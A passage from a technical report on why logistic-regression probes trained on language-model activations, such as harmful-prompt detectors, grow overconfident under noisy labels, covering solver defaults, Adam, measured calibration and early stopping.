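The margin also depends on the size of the private coordinates. If they were 0.1 instead of 1, the margin would be only 0.017 with ten flips but still about 1 without flips. The signal already separates correct labels, so the probe hardly uses the private coordinates until a label is wrong. Directions in which activations barely vary can therefore be harmless on clean data but produce very large weights on noisy data.

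Under ŵ, all 100 prompts have a signed logit of exactly 1, whether their labels are right or wrong. We therefore cannot tell which labels are wrong from the maximum-margin probe's training scores.

Gradient descent leaves a small difference between them because of the residual. Only prompt i's own loss moves its private weight. For a mislabelled prompt, that weight grows like 1.792 log t, so it grows at the rate 1.792/t. The rate must equal the prompt's pull, e^(−m), which means that m is log t − log 1.792. For a correctly labelled prompt m is log t − log 0.208. The gap is log(1.792/0.208), or 2.15, and it stays at that value as both logits grow. (Soudry and colleagues give the general formula for the residual when the support vectors span the data, as they do here.)

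Integrating gradient flow numerically from zero weights, with the loss summed over the prompts, gives approximately:

| t | Signed logit, right labels | Signed logit, wrong labels | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | −1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 16 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 87 |

At t = 1 the probe has learned the signal, but its predictions still disagree with the ten wrong labels. It has fitted all of them by about t = 4. At t = 10,000 it gives the right labels a score of 0.99998 and the wrong ones 0.9998, both of which round to 1.000. In this artificial dataset, someone could still pick out the ten wrong labels from the raw logits. With real activations, some correctly labelled prompts are also hard to fit, which would probably make the wrong labels harder to pick out.

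### What ends the growth in practice

With plain gradient descent, the number of steps often limits how large the weight norm gets. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues requires a step size below 8/s², where s is the largest singular value of the activation matrix X (the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector). In the 100-prompt example s² is 101, so the step size must be below 0.079. Reaching t = 100 then takes at least 1,260 steps, and reaching t = 10,000 takes at least 126,000. Averaging the loss over the prompts makes the allowed step size 100 times larger but doesn't change the number of steps.

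Many probes are instead trained with a ready-made solver, such as *LogisticRegression* in the widely used Python library scikit-learn. Its documentation lists three defaults that stop the weight norm from growing: a limit of 100 iterations, a tolerance of 0.0001 and a penalty on the weights.

A hundred iterations are more than enough for the default solver, L-BFGS, to produce extreme scores. L-BFGS approximates Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. In the one-weight case, a full Newton step adds 1 + e^(−w) to the weight, so the logit keeps growing by about 1 per step. Starting from zero, the weight reaches 2.00, 3.14 and 4.18 in the first three steps and 9.20 after eight, which gives a score of 0.9999. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs about 10,000 steps to reach the same score.

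The tolerance usually matters sooner. L-BFGS stops once every entry of the gradient is smaller than the tolerance. In the one-weight case, the gradient falls below 0.0001 when the logit passes 9.21, so a probe trained this way without a penalty would stop at a score of about 0.9999.

With more examples, the same tolerance can end training earlier. The development version of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* defines its objective as a mean over the examples, which divides each example's contribution to the gradient by n. With 100 prompts, the gradient for a private weight falls below 0.0001 once that prompt's signed logit exceeds about 4.6. With 3,175 prompts, the number in the cyber-attack training set of Kramár and colleagues, the threshold is about 0.8, so the solver could stop soon after fitting the wrong labels. These figures assume private coordinates of size 1, and larger coordinates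 would raise both thresholds.

The default penalty keeps the minimum of the training objective at a finite weight norm, however long the solver runs. In the current version, the parameter C sets the penalty's strength. Its default is 1, smaller values strengthen the penalty, and setting C to infinity removes it. From version 1.10, alpha, equal to 1/C, replaces C, and setting alpha to 0 removes the penalty. The penalty is equivalent to adding a ridge term (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the mean loss, with λ = alpha/n = 1/(Cn) for n training examples, so the default becomes weaker relative to the mean loss as the training set grows.

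According to a warning in the scikit-learn documentation, the columns of X must be linearly independent when alpha = 0, which is impossible if there are more dimensions (d) than examples (n). But meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a finite minimum, because by Cover's count almost every random labelling is separable until n approaches 2d.

Rounding eventually stops the growth if nothing else does first. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any logit above about 36.7 rounds to exactly 1, so the computed gradient for a positive example is exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens above about 16.6. An update can also be too small to change the weight it is added to. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart. With a step size of 0.1, the single weight in the earlier example would stop growing at about 12.3, after some two million steps. With the 64-bit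 inputs that scikit-learn recommends, rounding stops the growth far too late to keep scores moderate.

### How Adam changes the speed

Developers who train probes with a deep-learning library often use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradient shrinks, both averages shrink, so the ratio stays fairly large. The flattening of the loss therefore slows Adam far less than it slows gradient descent.

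In the one-weight case, 10,000 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 reach t = 10 and a logit of 2.18. Adam with the same step size and its usual averaging constants (0.9 and 0.999) reaches a logit of about 5.3, or a score of 0.995. The logit then rises at a nearly constant rate of about 0.4 per thousand steps. The average of the squared gradient lags behind the falling gradient, which keeps the rate below 1 per thousand steps.

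Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that if Adam's step sizes shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum, the training loss eventually falls at least exponentially in that sum. With gradient descent the loss falls only like 1/t, so Adam can reach very high scores in a training run where gradient descent would reach only moderate ones.

This analysis leaves out Adam's stability constant ε, a small number added to the denominator to prevent division by zero (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, they no longer cancel out of the ratio, and Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient. In the one-weight case, the gradient falls to 10⁻⁸ at a logit of 18.4, long after the probe's scores have become indistinguishable from 0 or 1 for most purposes.

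### How Adam changes the direction

Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam without ε also converges to a different separator, the one with the maximum margin in the max-norm. This norm measures the size of w by its largest entry instead of its length, so many moderate weights of equal size give w the same norm as a single weight of that size.

In the 100-prompt example, switching to the max norm removes the signal from the limiting direction. If the signal has weight v, the private weight must be at least 1 + v for a mislabelled prompt and at least 1 − v for a correctly labelled one. The largest entry is therefore smallest at v = 0, where all 100 private weights have size 1. Under Adam, the signal weight would settle near (log 9)/2, or 1.1, while the private weights kept growing. Under gradient descent, the signal weight also keeps growing, as about 0.79 log t. A single wrong label is enough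 to move the max-norm solution from v = 0.5 to v = 0.

The example exaggerates the effect because each prompt's peculiarity lies exactly along one coordinate. Rotating all the activations would not change how gradient descent behaves, but it would change the separator Adam finds. In real activations the peculiarities are probably spread over many coordinates, so we should not expect a probe trained with Adam to ignore its signal.

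With a positive ε, Adam turns towards the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent, but only very late. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate the delay for shrinking step sizes. By the time the updates become proportional to the gradient, the weight norm is already of order log(1/ε). Changing the direction of such a long vector takes a movement of comparable length, and by then the distance the weights move grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes. If the step size shrinks like one over the square root of the step number, the updates become proportional to the gradient after on the order of (log 1/ε)² steps, while turning towards the maximum-margin direction takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε.

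Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. At the smallest ε, 10⁻¹¹, the updates had become almost proportional to the gradient, yet about 83% of the gap in ordinary margin remained between the max-norm solution and the best one. A probe trained with Adam for an ordinary length of time is therefore unlikely to reach the maximum-margin direction that gradient descent approaches.

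These results are for Adam when every step uses the full training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per step, and constructs datasets on which Adam without ε does converge to the ordinary maximum-margin separator. Mini-batches lie between the two, so the batch size can affect the direction too. Momentum seems to matter less, since Soudry and colleagues found no qualitative change in direction when they added it to gradient descent.

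### The scale of the activations

Multiplying every activation by a constant c multiplies the margin by c and divides ‖ŵ‖ by c, so weight norms from different layers or models aren't directly comparable. The logits under ŵ stay the same, but training reaches them at a different speed. In the one-weight case with x = c, the logit z satisfies

z + e^z − 1 = c²t.

At a fixed step size, making the activations ten times as large makes gradient descent a hundred times as fast, which adds about 4.6 to the logit late in training. But the largest safe step size falls a hundredfold, so a developer who always uses it gets no speedup. If a few dimensions are much larger than the rest, they force a small step size on all of them, and the probe is slow to use the others. Adam's usual steps hardly depend on the gradient's size, so with Adam, larger activations make the logits grow faster.

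Scaling dimensions by different amounts changes the maximum-margin separator. A common preparation is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the 100-prompt example, a private coordinate is 1 for one prompt and 0 for the other 99, so its standard deviation is only about 0.1. Standardising stretches it to about 10, however small it was originally. If the classes are balanced, the weight on the signal in ŵ then drops from 0.79 to about 0.40, because memorising a prompt through its private coordinate now adds much less to the weight norm.

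Standardising still has practical advantages. The scikit-learn documentation guarantees fast convergence for the SAG and SAGA solvers only if the features have similar scales. Scale can also make the choice of optimiser matter more. In a two-dimensional example where Soudry and colleagues multiplied one feature by 20, gradient descent approached the ordinary maximum-margin direction, but Adam had not after two million passes through the data.

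## How far the scores depart from the true frequencies

A probe can be overconfident even if its training data are not separable. The training loss then has a minimum, where no rescaling of the weights lowers it any further. For training examples with labels yᵢ (1 or 0), logits zᵢ and scores sᵢ, this means that

Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)zᵢ = 0.

The logits have the right scale for the training examples but are too large for new ones, because the probe has fitted noise in the training labels that doesn't recur in new labels. As the training set gets closer to being separable, fewer misclassified examples remain to limit the scale. At the separability boundary, the scale that best fits the training labels becomes infinite.

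### Overconfidence without separability

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent Gaussian features, so d/n was 0.2. They drew the labels from a logistic model whose true logits had a standard deviation of 2.24. With these settings, the fitted weights are on average about 1.5 times the true ones. Each weight also has a random error with a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the textbook formula.

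Both effects make the scores too extreme. The inflation stretches every logit away from 0. The random errors add noise to the logit of each new example, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 in this simulation. When a logit is very high, part of its value is usually due to that noise.

For Gaussian features, Bai and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula. Let w* be the true weights, θ the angle between w and w*, and Z a standard normal variable. Among new examples with logit z, the share of positives is

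E[σ(kz + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z)], where k = ‖w*‖ cos θ/‖w‖.

The factor k shrinks the logit to the average true logit of such examples. The term in Z is the part of the true logit that the probe misses. It pulls the frequency further towards 0.5 because the sigmoid flattens out away from zero. When the average is positive, a true logit above it raises the probability by less than one equally far below lowers it.

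In the simulation of Sur and Candès, θ is about 32° and k about 0.48. The formula then gives:

| Score | Frequency if inflation were the only error | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

These scores are badly overconfident although the labels came from exactly the kind of model that logistic regression assumes.

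Zhao and colleagues prove that the inflation factor depends only on d/n and the signal strength, even if the features are correlated. The theory also gave accurate confidence intervals in their test on simulated genetic data with 5,000 examples and 1,454 non-Gaussian features. The signal strength is unknown in practice, so Sur and Candès fit smaller and smaller random subsets of the data until the subsets become separable, and estimate the signal strength from the size at which this happens.

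With more data, the scores remain overconfident, but by less. Bai and colleagues prove that when the number of examples n is large compared with the dimension d, a score above 0.5 is too high by approximately a constant times d/n. For true weights of length 1 and a score of 0.9, the constant is about 1.3, so the score is too high by about 0.013 with 100 examples per dimension and 0.065 with 20. At d = 4,096, 100 examples per dimension means about 410,000 labels, far more than most probes have.

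Classical statistics instead keeps d fixed as n grows, and the calibration error at a given score is then about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues argue that letting d grow with n is more realistic.

They also checked the result outside its assumptions by running logistic regression on images from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 examples and 3,072 inputs. The classifier was overconfident on the true labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model. (The direction depends partly on the shape of the sigmoid. With a different curve, one that is convex just above 0, Bai and colleagues obtained slight underconfidence for scores between 0.50 and 0.51.)

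### Past the separability boundary

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) tracks the calibration error across the boundary. In its model, the activations are Gaussian, and a label is positive if w*·x plus random noise is above 0. The signal w*·x has standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation τ. At τ = 2, the labels are so noisy that even a probe with exactly the right direction would disagree with 35% of them.

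Let r be the standard deviation of the probe's logits on new examples, which is proportional to the weight norm. As n and d grow with n/d fixed, the calibration error at a score p with logit z becomes

p − Φ(z cos θ / (r√(sin²θ + τ²))),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Dividing z by r measures how far the example lies from the hyperplane. Under the square root, sin²θ is the variance of the signal that the probe misses, and τ² is the variance of the disturbance.

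Clarté and colleagues plot this error for a score of 0.75 at τ = 2, with a penalty so small that it has practically no effect. The error is 0.25 when n/d is below about 2.4, where the training data are separable, and it falls as n/d rises above that point. (Candès and Sur's boundary formula gives about 2.2 for these labels.)

An error of 0.25 means a score of 0.75 corresponds to a true frequency of 0.5. On separable data r grows without limit, so the fraction inside Φ tends to 0, and Φ(0) is 0.5. Geometrically, a score of 0.75 requires a logit of 1.10. When the weights are very large, only points almost on the hyperplane have a logit that small, and their labels are equally likely to be positive or negative.

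When r is 100, fewer than 2% of new examples score between 0.1 and 0.9, and about 93% score below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. At τ = 2, at least 35% of these predictions disagree with the label, however good the probe's direction is.

When practically all scores are 0 or 1, the ECE equals the error rate. The gap between score and frequency is the share of negatives among examples that score 1, and the share of positives among those that score 0. The average of these two gaps, weighted by the number of examples at each score, is the overall share of wrong predictions. A saturated probe therefore has a low ECE only if it almost always predicts the label used in the test correctly.

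Overconfidence can be avoided even when the data are separable. The Bayes-optimal classifier averages its predictions over all possible weight vectors, in proportion to their probability given the data, instead of relying on a single one. Clarté and colleagues prove that its scores are calibrated at every n/d. With very few examples, the scores stay close to 0.5. But computing them requires τ and the distribution of the true weights, which nobody knows for a real probe.

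Miscalibration is hard to detect from accuracy. At τ = 0.5 and n/d = 10, where the data are no longer separable, logistic regression is clearly overconfident, but its error rate is 0.174, compared with 0.173 for the Bayes-optimal classifier.

### New prompts in the 100-prompt example

In the earlier example with ten wrong labels, a new prompt has the signal coordinate but none of the training prompts' private coordinates. A new harmful prompt has signal +1, so its logit is the signal weight v, which grows like 0.79 log t.

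At a flip rate of 10%, the highest calibrated logit is 2.20. The term 0.79 log t passes this value when t is about 16. At t = 1,000,000, the term reaches about 10.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.99998, but the recorded label matches the predicted class only 90% of the time.

The actual logits are higher still, because the residual adds about 1.5 when training starts from zero weights. Integrating gradient flow gives approximately:

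| t | Logit | Score | Log loss, noisy labels | Log loss, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 0.9998 | 0.88 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 0.999996 | 1.24 | 0.000004 |

At t = 1 the score is almost perfectly calibrated to the noisy labels. The losses on the ten wrong training labels still keep the signal weight near log 9. Once the private weights have fitted those labels, the ten prompts produce hardly any gradient, so they no longer limit the signal weight.

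By the end, the log loss on new noisy labels is much higher than the 0.69 that a constant score of 0.5 would give, but the log loss on clean labels is almost zero. The probe classifies every new prompt correctly, so its extreme scores correctly indicate whether a prompt is harmful but overstate how often the recorded label will agree. At t = 10, the score of 0.96 is too high for the noisy label, which is positive 90% of the time, and too low for the clean label, which is always positive.

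Bai and colleagues note more generally that, for separable data, a classifier with very large weights is overconfident unless the activation almost determines the label. When labels are flipped at random, the activation can never determine the noisy label, though it may well determine the clean one.

### Errors from memorised labels

The example is unusually favourable to the probe because new prompts share only the signal with the training prompts. Real prompts have topics, phrases and formats in common, so weights that memorise one prompt also affect the scores of others.

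Suppose a harmful training prompt was mislabelled "harmless", and a new harmful prompt has 0.7 of the training prompt's private coordinate. At t = 1 the memorising weight is still small, and the new prompt gets a score of 0.83. At t = 1,000,000 that weight is about 25.6 in size, while the signal weight is 12.4. The new prompt's logit is then 12.4 − 0.7 × 25.6, or about −5.5. Its score is 0.004, so the probe gives it the same wrong label with great confidence.

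Small overlaps can have the same effect if there are many of them. Suppose each new prompt has a random value on each of the 100 private coordinates, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its private part is then about as large in total as that of a training prompt. At t = 1 the memorising weights add a standard deviation of only about 0.3 to the logit, which causes practically no errors. At t = 1,000,000 they add a standard deviation of 8.6, while the mean logit for harmful prompts is 12.4. About 7% of harmful prompts then score below 0.5, and 2.4% score below 0.01. If all the training labels had been right, training for this long would have caused practically no errors.

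The extreme scores are now overconfident about the clean label as well. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, about 97% of the prompts that score above 0.99 are harmful, and about 88% have the recorded label "harmful". Most of these prompts score above 0.9999.

The memorised labels have tilted the probe's direction away from the signal, and the growing norm pushes its scores towards 0 and 1 whether its predictions are right or wrong. Suppose the activations are Gaussian, with equal variance in all directions, and a hyperplane through their mean separates the clean labels. A probe whose hyperplane also passes through the mean, at an angle of 30° to the true one, misclassifies 30/180 of new examples, or about 17%. If a tenth of the test labels are also flipped, its predictions differ from about 23% of them. Once its scores have saturated, its ECE is therefore 0.17 against clean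 labels and 0.23 against noisy ones.

The effect on the scores depends on how much prompts overlap. If the part of the activation specific to a new prompt pointed in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, only a small part of it would lie along the 100 private coordinates. The memorising weights would then add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 to the logit of 12.4, and errors would be extremely rare. Real activations vary mostly in a limited number of shared directions, so they probably overlap more.

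### Measured calibration of probes on language models

Measured ECEs for linear probes range from below 0.01 to 0.5. Mishra and colleagues call the raw scores of their medical probes severely miscalibrated. They trained each probe on 800 statements, a right and a wrong answer for each of 400 facts, using activations with at least 2,304 dimensions. Such a probe could probably have fitted any labelling, and a ridge penalty kept its weights finite. Their ECEs are rough because each comes from 100 test statements in ten bins. With scores spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would get an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

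The most detailed comparison of architectures is by Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. Kale trained probes on five open models to predict whether the model's answer to a question was correct. Some probes used an activation from before the model answered, others one from afterwards. In the comparison, each probe had 600 training examples and 400 test examples per subject area. The mean ECEs for probes on activations from after the answer were:

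| Type of probe | Factual | Logic | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1 layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 2 layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

(Ridge regression here means fitting the labels 0 and 1 by penalised least squares. A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network.)

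Logistic regression was also the best calibrated of the four before the answer, with ECEs from 0.156 to 0.275. Kale attributes the multilayer perceptrons' poor results to overfitting. Their ECEs on maths are close to the 0.5 that a probe would get by assigning scores of 0 and 1 at random. This suggests their scores were extreme and often wrong.

The training data for Kale's logistic probes were probably not separable, because Kale first reduced the activations to the 128 directions in which they varied most, which made d/n about 0.21. In Sur and Candès's simulation, which had almost the same ratio, a score of 0.9 corresponded to a frequency of 0.69. Overconfidence on this scale could explain much of the measured error even if all the labels were right, although an ECE doesn't show whether scores are too extreme or too moderate. The ECE also varied with the layer. For factual questions on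 Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE after the answer was 0.09 at layer 16 and 0.18 at layer 32. For maths questions on Qwen3-7B, the ECE before the answer reached 0.50 at layer 16.

Kale also varied the number of training examples. Averaged over the five models and three subject areas, the ECE after the answer fell from 0.245 with 25 examples to 0.167 with 500. Before the answer, it fell from 0.303 to 0.225. Twenty-five activations are almost certainly linearly independent, so the smaller sets would have been separable whatever their labels. The direction of the change fits the theory, but probes trained on 25 examples make more mistakes, which also raises the ECE.

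Graded labels improved calibration. Kale trained some probes on activations from before the answer, using as labels the scores of a probe that had access to the answer. With 500 examples, their average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.225 for probes trained on the usual labels of 0 and 1. Training on a graded label of 0.8 does not push the probe's score to 1.

Kale found that extra layers do harm, but *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two-layer perceptrons performed no differently from linear probes. Those probes used activations averaged over tokens, which may partly explain the different result.

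The training loss can also affect calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains linear regressions to predict whether a language model's verdict on another model's output is right, using the Brier score, a squared error, as the loss. This loss has a minimum at finite weights even on separable data, because a linear regression that outputs every training label exactly cannot lower its loss further. On tasks with objectively correct answers, these probes were better calibrated than every baseline on all six models tested. But squared error does not guarantee good calibration, since Kale's ridge regressions also used it and were less well calibrated than logistic regression.

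*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* reports ECEs of at most 0.010 for its probes. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the probes had ECEs of 0.007 and 0.010, while RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, had 0.033. The probes' low ECEs don't necessarily mean that their weights were moderate, because a completely saturated probe would also have an ECE that low if it misclassified at most one example in a hundred.

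Forecasting is a harder task, so a low ECE there is better evidence that a probe's scores are moderate. The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* had an ECE of 0.044, which rose to 0.064 and 0.140 on questions from two sources outside its training data. On both sources, the probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities.

We know of no experiment that measures a language-model probe's calibration after flipping a known share of its training labels, or after training the same probe for different lengths of time. The existing comparisons can't replace such an experiment because they don't report a flip rate. For example, Kale labelled factual answers by exact matching against reference answers, which can mark a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. The ECE was still lowest on factual questions, perhaps because correctness was easier to predict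 there.

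## Early stopping

In the 100-prompt example, a probe trained until t = 1 gives a new harmful prompt a score of 0.90, which is the calibrated value for a flip rate of 10%. The training loss falls both before and after t = 1, so it doesn't indicate when to stop. The probe is calibrated at t = 1 because gradient descent fits the features that many prompts share before it fits those specific to each prompt.

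### The signal's head start

At zero weights, every score is 0.5 and every prompt pulls its logit towards the recorded label with a strength of 0.5. Ninety prompts pull the signal weight up and the ten mislabelled ones pull it down, so it grows at a rate of 45 − 5 = 40. Only one prompt pulls on each private weight, so that weight grows at a rate of 0.5. The signal therefore raises logits 80 times as fast as a private coordinate does.

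This fast growth soon ends. As the correctly labelled prompts approach their labels, their pull weakens, while the pull of the mislabelled prompts gets stronger. The two sides balance when the score is 0.9, with ninety pulls of 0.1 against ten of 0.9. The signal weight then stays near log 9 while the private weights catch up:

| t | Score of a new harmful prompt | Private weight, wrong labels | Signed logit, wrong labels |
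|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.07 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.24 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Between t = 0.3 and t = 3 the score rises only from 0.89 to 0.92, so the stopping time doesn't have to be exact in this example. Stopping earlier in this window is safer for prompts that resemble a mislabelled one. A new harmful prompt with 0.7 of a mislabelled prompt's private coordinate scores 0.87 at t = 0.3 but only 0.71 at t = 3.

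With n prompts, a flip rate of η and private coordinates of size c, a probe learns the signal n(1 − 2η)/c² times as fast as it memorises the labels. This ratio shrinks as the labels get worse, or if individual prompts differ from each other much more than the two classes do. With 100 prompts, a flip rate of 10% and c = 10, the ratio is 0.8, so the probe memorises labels about as fast as it learns the signal.

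Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove that a linear classifier goes through these two phases on data from two Gaussian clusters. Early on, gradient descent moves the classifier roughly towards the correct separator, and it gets better at predicting the true labels, even those of mislabelled examples. Later, the mislabelled examples dominate the gradient, and in the limit the classifier memorises every wrong label. The proof requires each cluster to have a small spread, which fits the formula for the head start.

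Liu and colleagues also saw a deep network fit clean labels before noisy ones when trained on images with 40% of the labels flipped. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small neural networks can fit noisy labels first, on both modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, if every step uses the full training set. This effect weakens or disappears with small batches. These networks were not linear probes, but the result is a reason to check that a probe fits clean labels first before relying on early stopping.

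### Calibration at a well-chosen stopping time

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that early stopping can produce calibrated scores in a much broader setting. They assume that the activations are Gaussian and that a label is positive with probability σ(w*·x), where w* is the vector of true weights. The true logits are limited in size, so the labels stay uncertain however much data there is. The activations vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, so the training set is separable. Their total variance is finite, so most of these directions carry very little of it.

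Their calibration error is the average squared difference between the score and the true probability for the same activation. Requiring this error to be zero is stricter than requiring calibration as defined earlier, because a calibrated probe that gives every case the same score usually has a nonzero error. If the error is zero, the scores are also calibrated in the ordinary sense.

The proof compares the probe's training loss with that of the true weights, w*. The true weights don't fit the training labels perfectly, because some examples received the less likely label. Gradient descent starts from zero weights with a higher loss, which falls below that of the true weights and continues towards zero. Wu and colleagues stop at the first step where the loss is no higher than that of the true weights. A more general version of the theorem uses only the part of w* that matters most for the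 logits. A lemma shows that the weights at this point cannot be much longer than the true ones. As n grows, the stopped probe's expected log loss approaches the lowest possible value, and its calibration error goes to zero.

How fast the bound on the excess loss shrinks with the number of examples, n, depends on how the variance is spread over the directions. If the variance of the i-th direction falls like 1/i² and the true weights mostly use the leading directions, the bound shrinks roughly like n^(−2/3), so ten times as much data reduces it to about a fifth. If d directions all have the same variance, the bound is of order d/n, which is too loose to be useful when the probe has more dimensions than examples.

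Without early stopping on the same problem, the weight norm goes to infinity while the direction converges. Wu and colleagues show that the calibration error then stays above a positive constant, however large n is. The constant depends on the signal strength. For example, if the true probabilities are all close to 0.5, scores of 0 and 1 have a squared error of about 0.25. The expected log loss grows without limit because the probe gets some new examples wrong and its logits on them keep growing.

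Rescaling a fully trained probe could correct the size of its logits but not a bad weight direction, so Wu and colleagues also study the classification error, which doesn't depend on the weight norm. They consider problems with n training examples and about n log n directions, only a few of which carry the signal. In these problems, every classifier that separates the training data has an error rate at least a constant times 1/√(log n) above the minimum. Halving this bound from its value at n = 1,000 requires n = 10¹². The early-stopped probe needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given excess error, while any separating classifier needs exponentially many. Theorists have found that the maximum-margin classifier generalises well in other high-dimensional settings, and Wu and colleagues say that their results do not contradict this.

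A simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions illustrates the theory. The variance of the i-th dimension is 1/i², and the true weights are 1 in the first 100 dimensions and 0 in the rest. The true logits have a standard deviation of about 1.28, and even the true weights would misclassify about 29% of new examples. The log loss and classification error on new data both come close to their minimum at a suitable stopping time, then rise as the probe starts to fit every training label.

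### What the theorems leave open for noisy labels

The stopping times in these theorems depend on the true weights, which a developer doesn't know. Wu and colleagues describe their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, so it doesn't provide a usable way to choose one.

In the 100-prompt example we do know the right weights. A signal weight of log 9 and no private weights give a training loss of 0.325. Gradient flow reaches that loss at about t = 0.12, when a new harmful prompt scores 0.85. The rule therefore stops training a little early, and the scores are slightly too close to 0.5, even as probabilities of the noisy labels.

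A developer with a good estimate of the flip rate could imitate this rule. If the activation determines the clean label and flips are random, no score can have an expected loss on noisy labels below

−η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η),

which is 0.325 at η = 0.1. A training loss below this value is a sign that the probe has begun to memorise. If some cases are truly ambiguous, however, the lowest achievable loss is higher than the formula gives, and a developer who relied on it would stop too late.

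Flipped labels also break the assumption that labels follow a logistic model. With random flips, the probability of a positive label always lies between η and 1 − η, but the sigmoid of a linear logit approaches 0 and 1 for extreme activations, so no linear probe can match these probabilities everywhere. Wu and colleagues note that without this assumption, a bound on the log loss still holds, but the guarantees for calibration and classification error do not.

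*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) extends the theory of classification error to flipped labels. The activations come from two Gaussian clusters, and each label flips with the same probability. If the variance falls off quickly across directions, the excess error of gradient descent with a suitable stopping time shrinks with n at the best possible worst-case rate. When the variance falls exponentially, that rate is (log n)/n. By contrast, if d is about n log n, every classifier that fits the noisy training labels exactly has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/log n.

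Buna and colleagues ran simulations with 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions and a label flip rate of 10%. The excess error first fell and then rose as the probe approached an exact fit. The stopping rule ends training once the weight norm reaches four times that of an ideal weight vector. It again requires unknown quantities, and Buna and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use.

### Validation loss or validation error

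Most developers choose the stopping time with a validation set, which is labelled examples kept out of training. They can track either the log loss on this set or the share of examples that the probe misclassifies, and the two often give different stopping times.

Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least as fast as log t. Late in training, the logits grow like log t, so the loss on a correctly classified example goes to zero, while the loss on a misclassified one is roughly the magnitude of its logit. With 1,000 validation examples, one example misclassified by a typical margin adds only about 0.002 to the mean loss for each tenfold increase in t, but in the long run the falling loss on correctly classified examples can't offset this increase.

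They conclude that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the classifier is getting worse, and they advise developers to watch the validation error instead. Their convolutional network from 2017, trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10, is an example:

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
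| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss is lowest at 50 passes of the listed times, and validation error is lowest at 4,000, by which time the loss has more than doubled. If the correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the loss, the average misclassified image has a loss of about 13, which corresponds to a predicted probability of around two in a million for the true class.

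This advice seems to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues because the two papers have different aims and assume different data. Validation error depends on which side of the hyperplane each example lies, so it suits a developer who only needs correct classifications. Validation loss is more suitable if the scores will be read as probabilities, because it also depends on the size of the logits. The network above is a better classifier after 4,000 passes than after 50, but its probabilities are likely much worse.

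Whether late training improves the probe's direction depends on the noise. If the classes are nearly separable in the whole population, a larger margin on the training set usually helps on new data too. If many labels are wrong or unpredictable, the probe can reach a positive margin only by fitting them, which tilts its direction away from the signal. Classification error then also rises late in training, as in the simulations of Wu, Buna and their colleagues.

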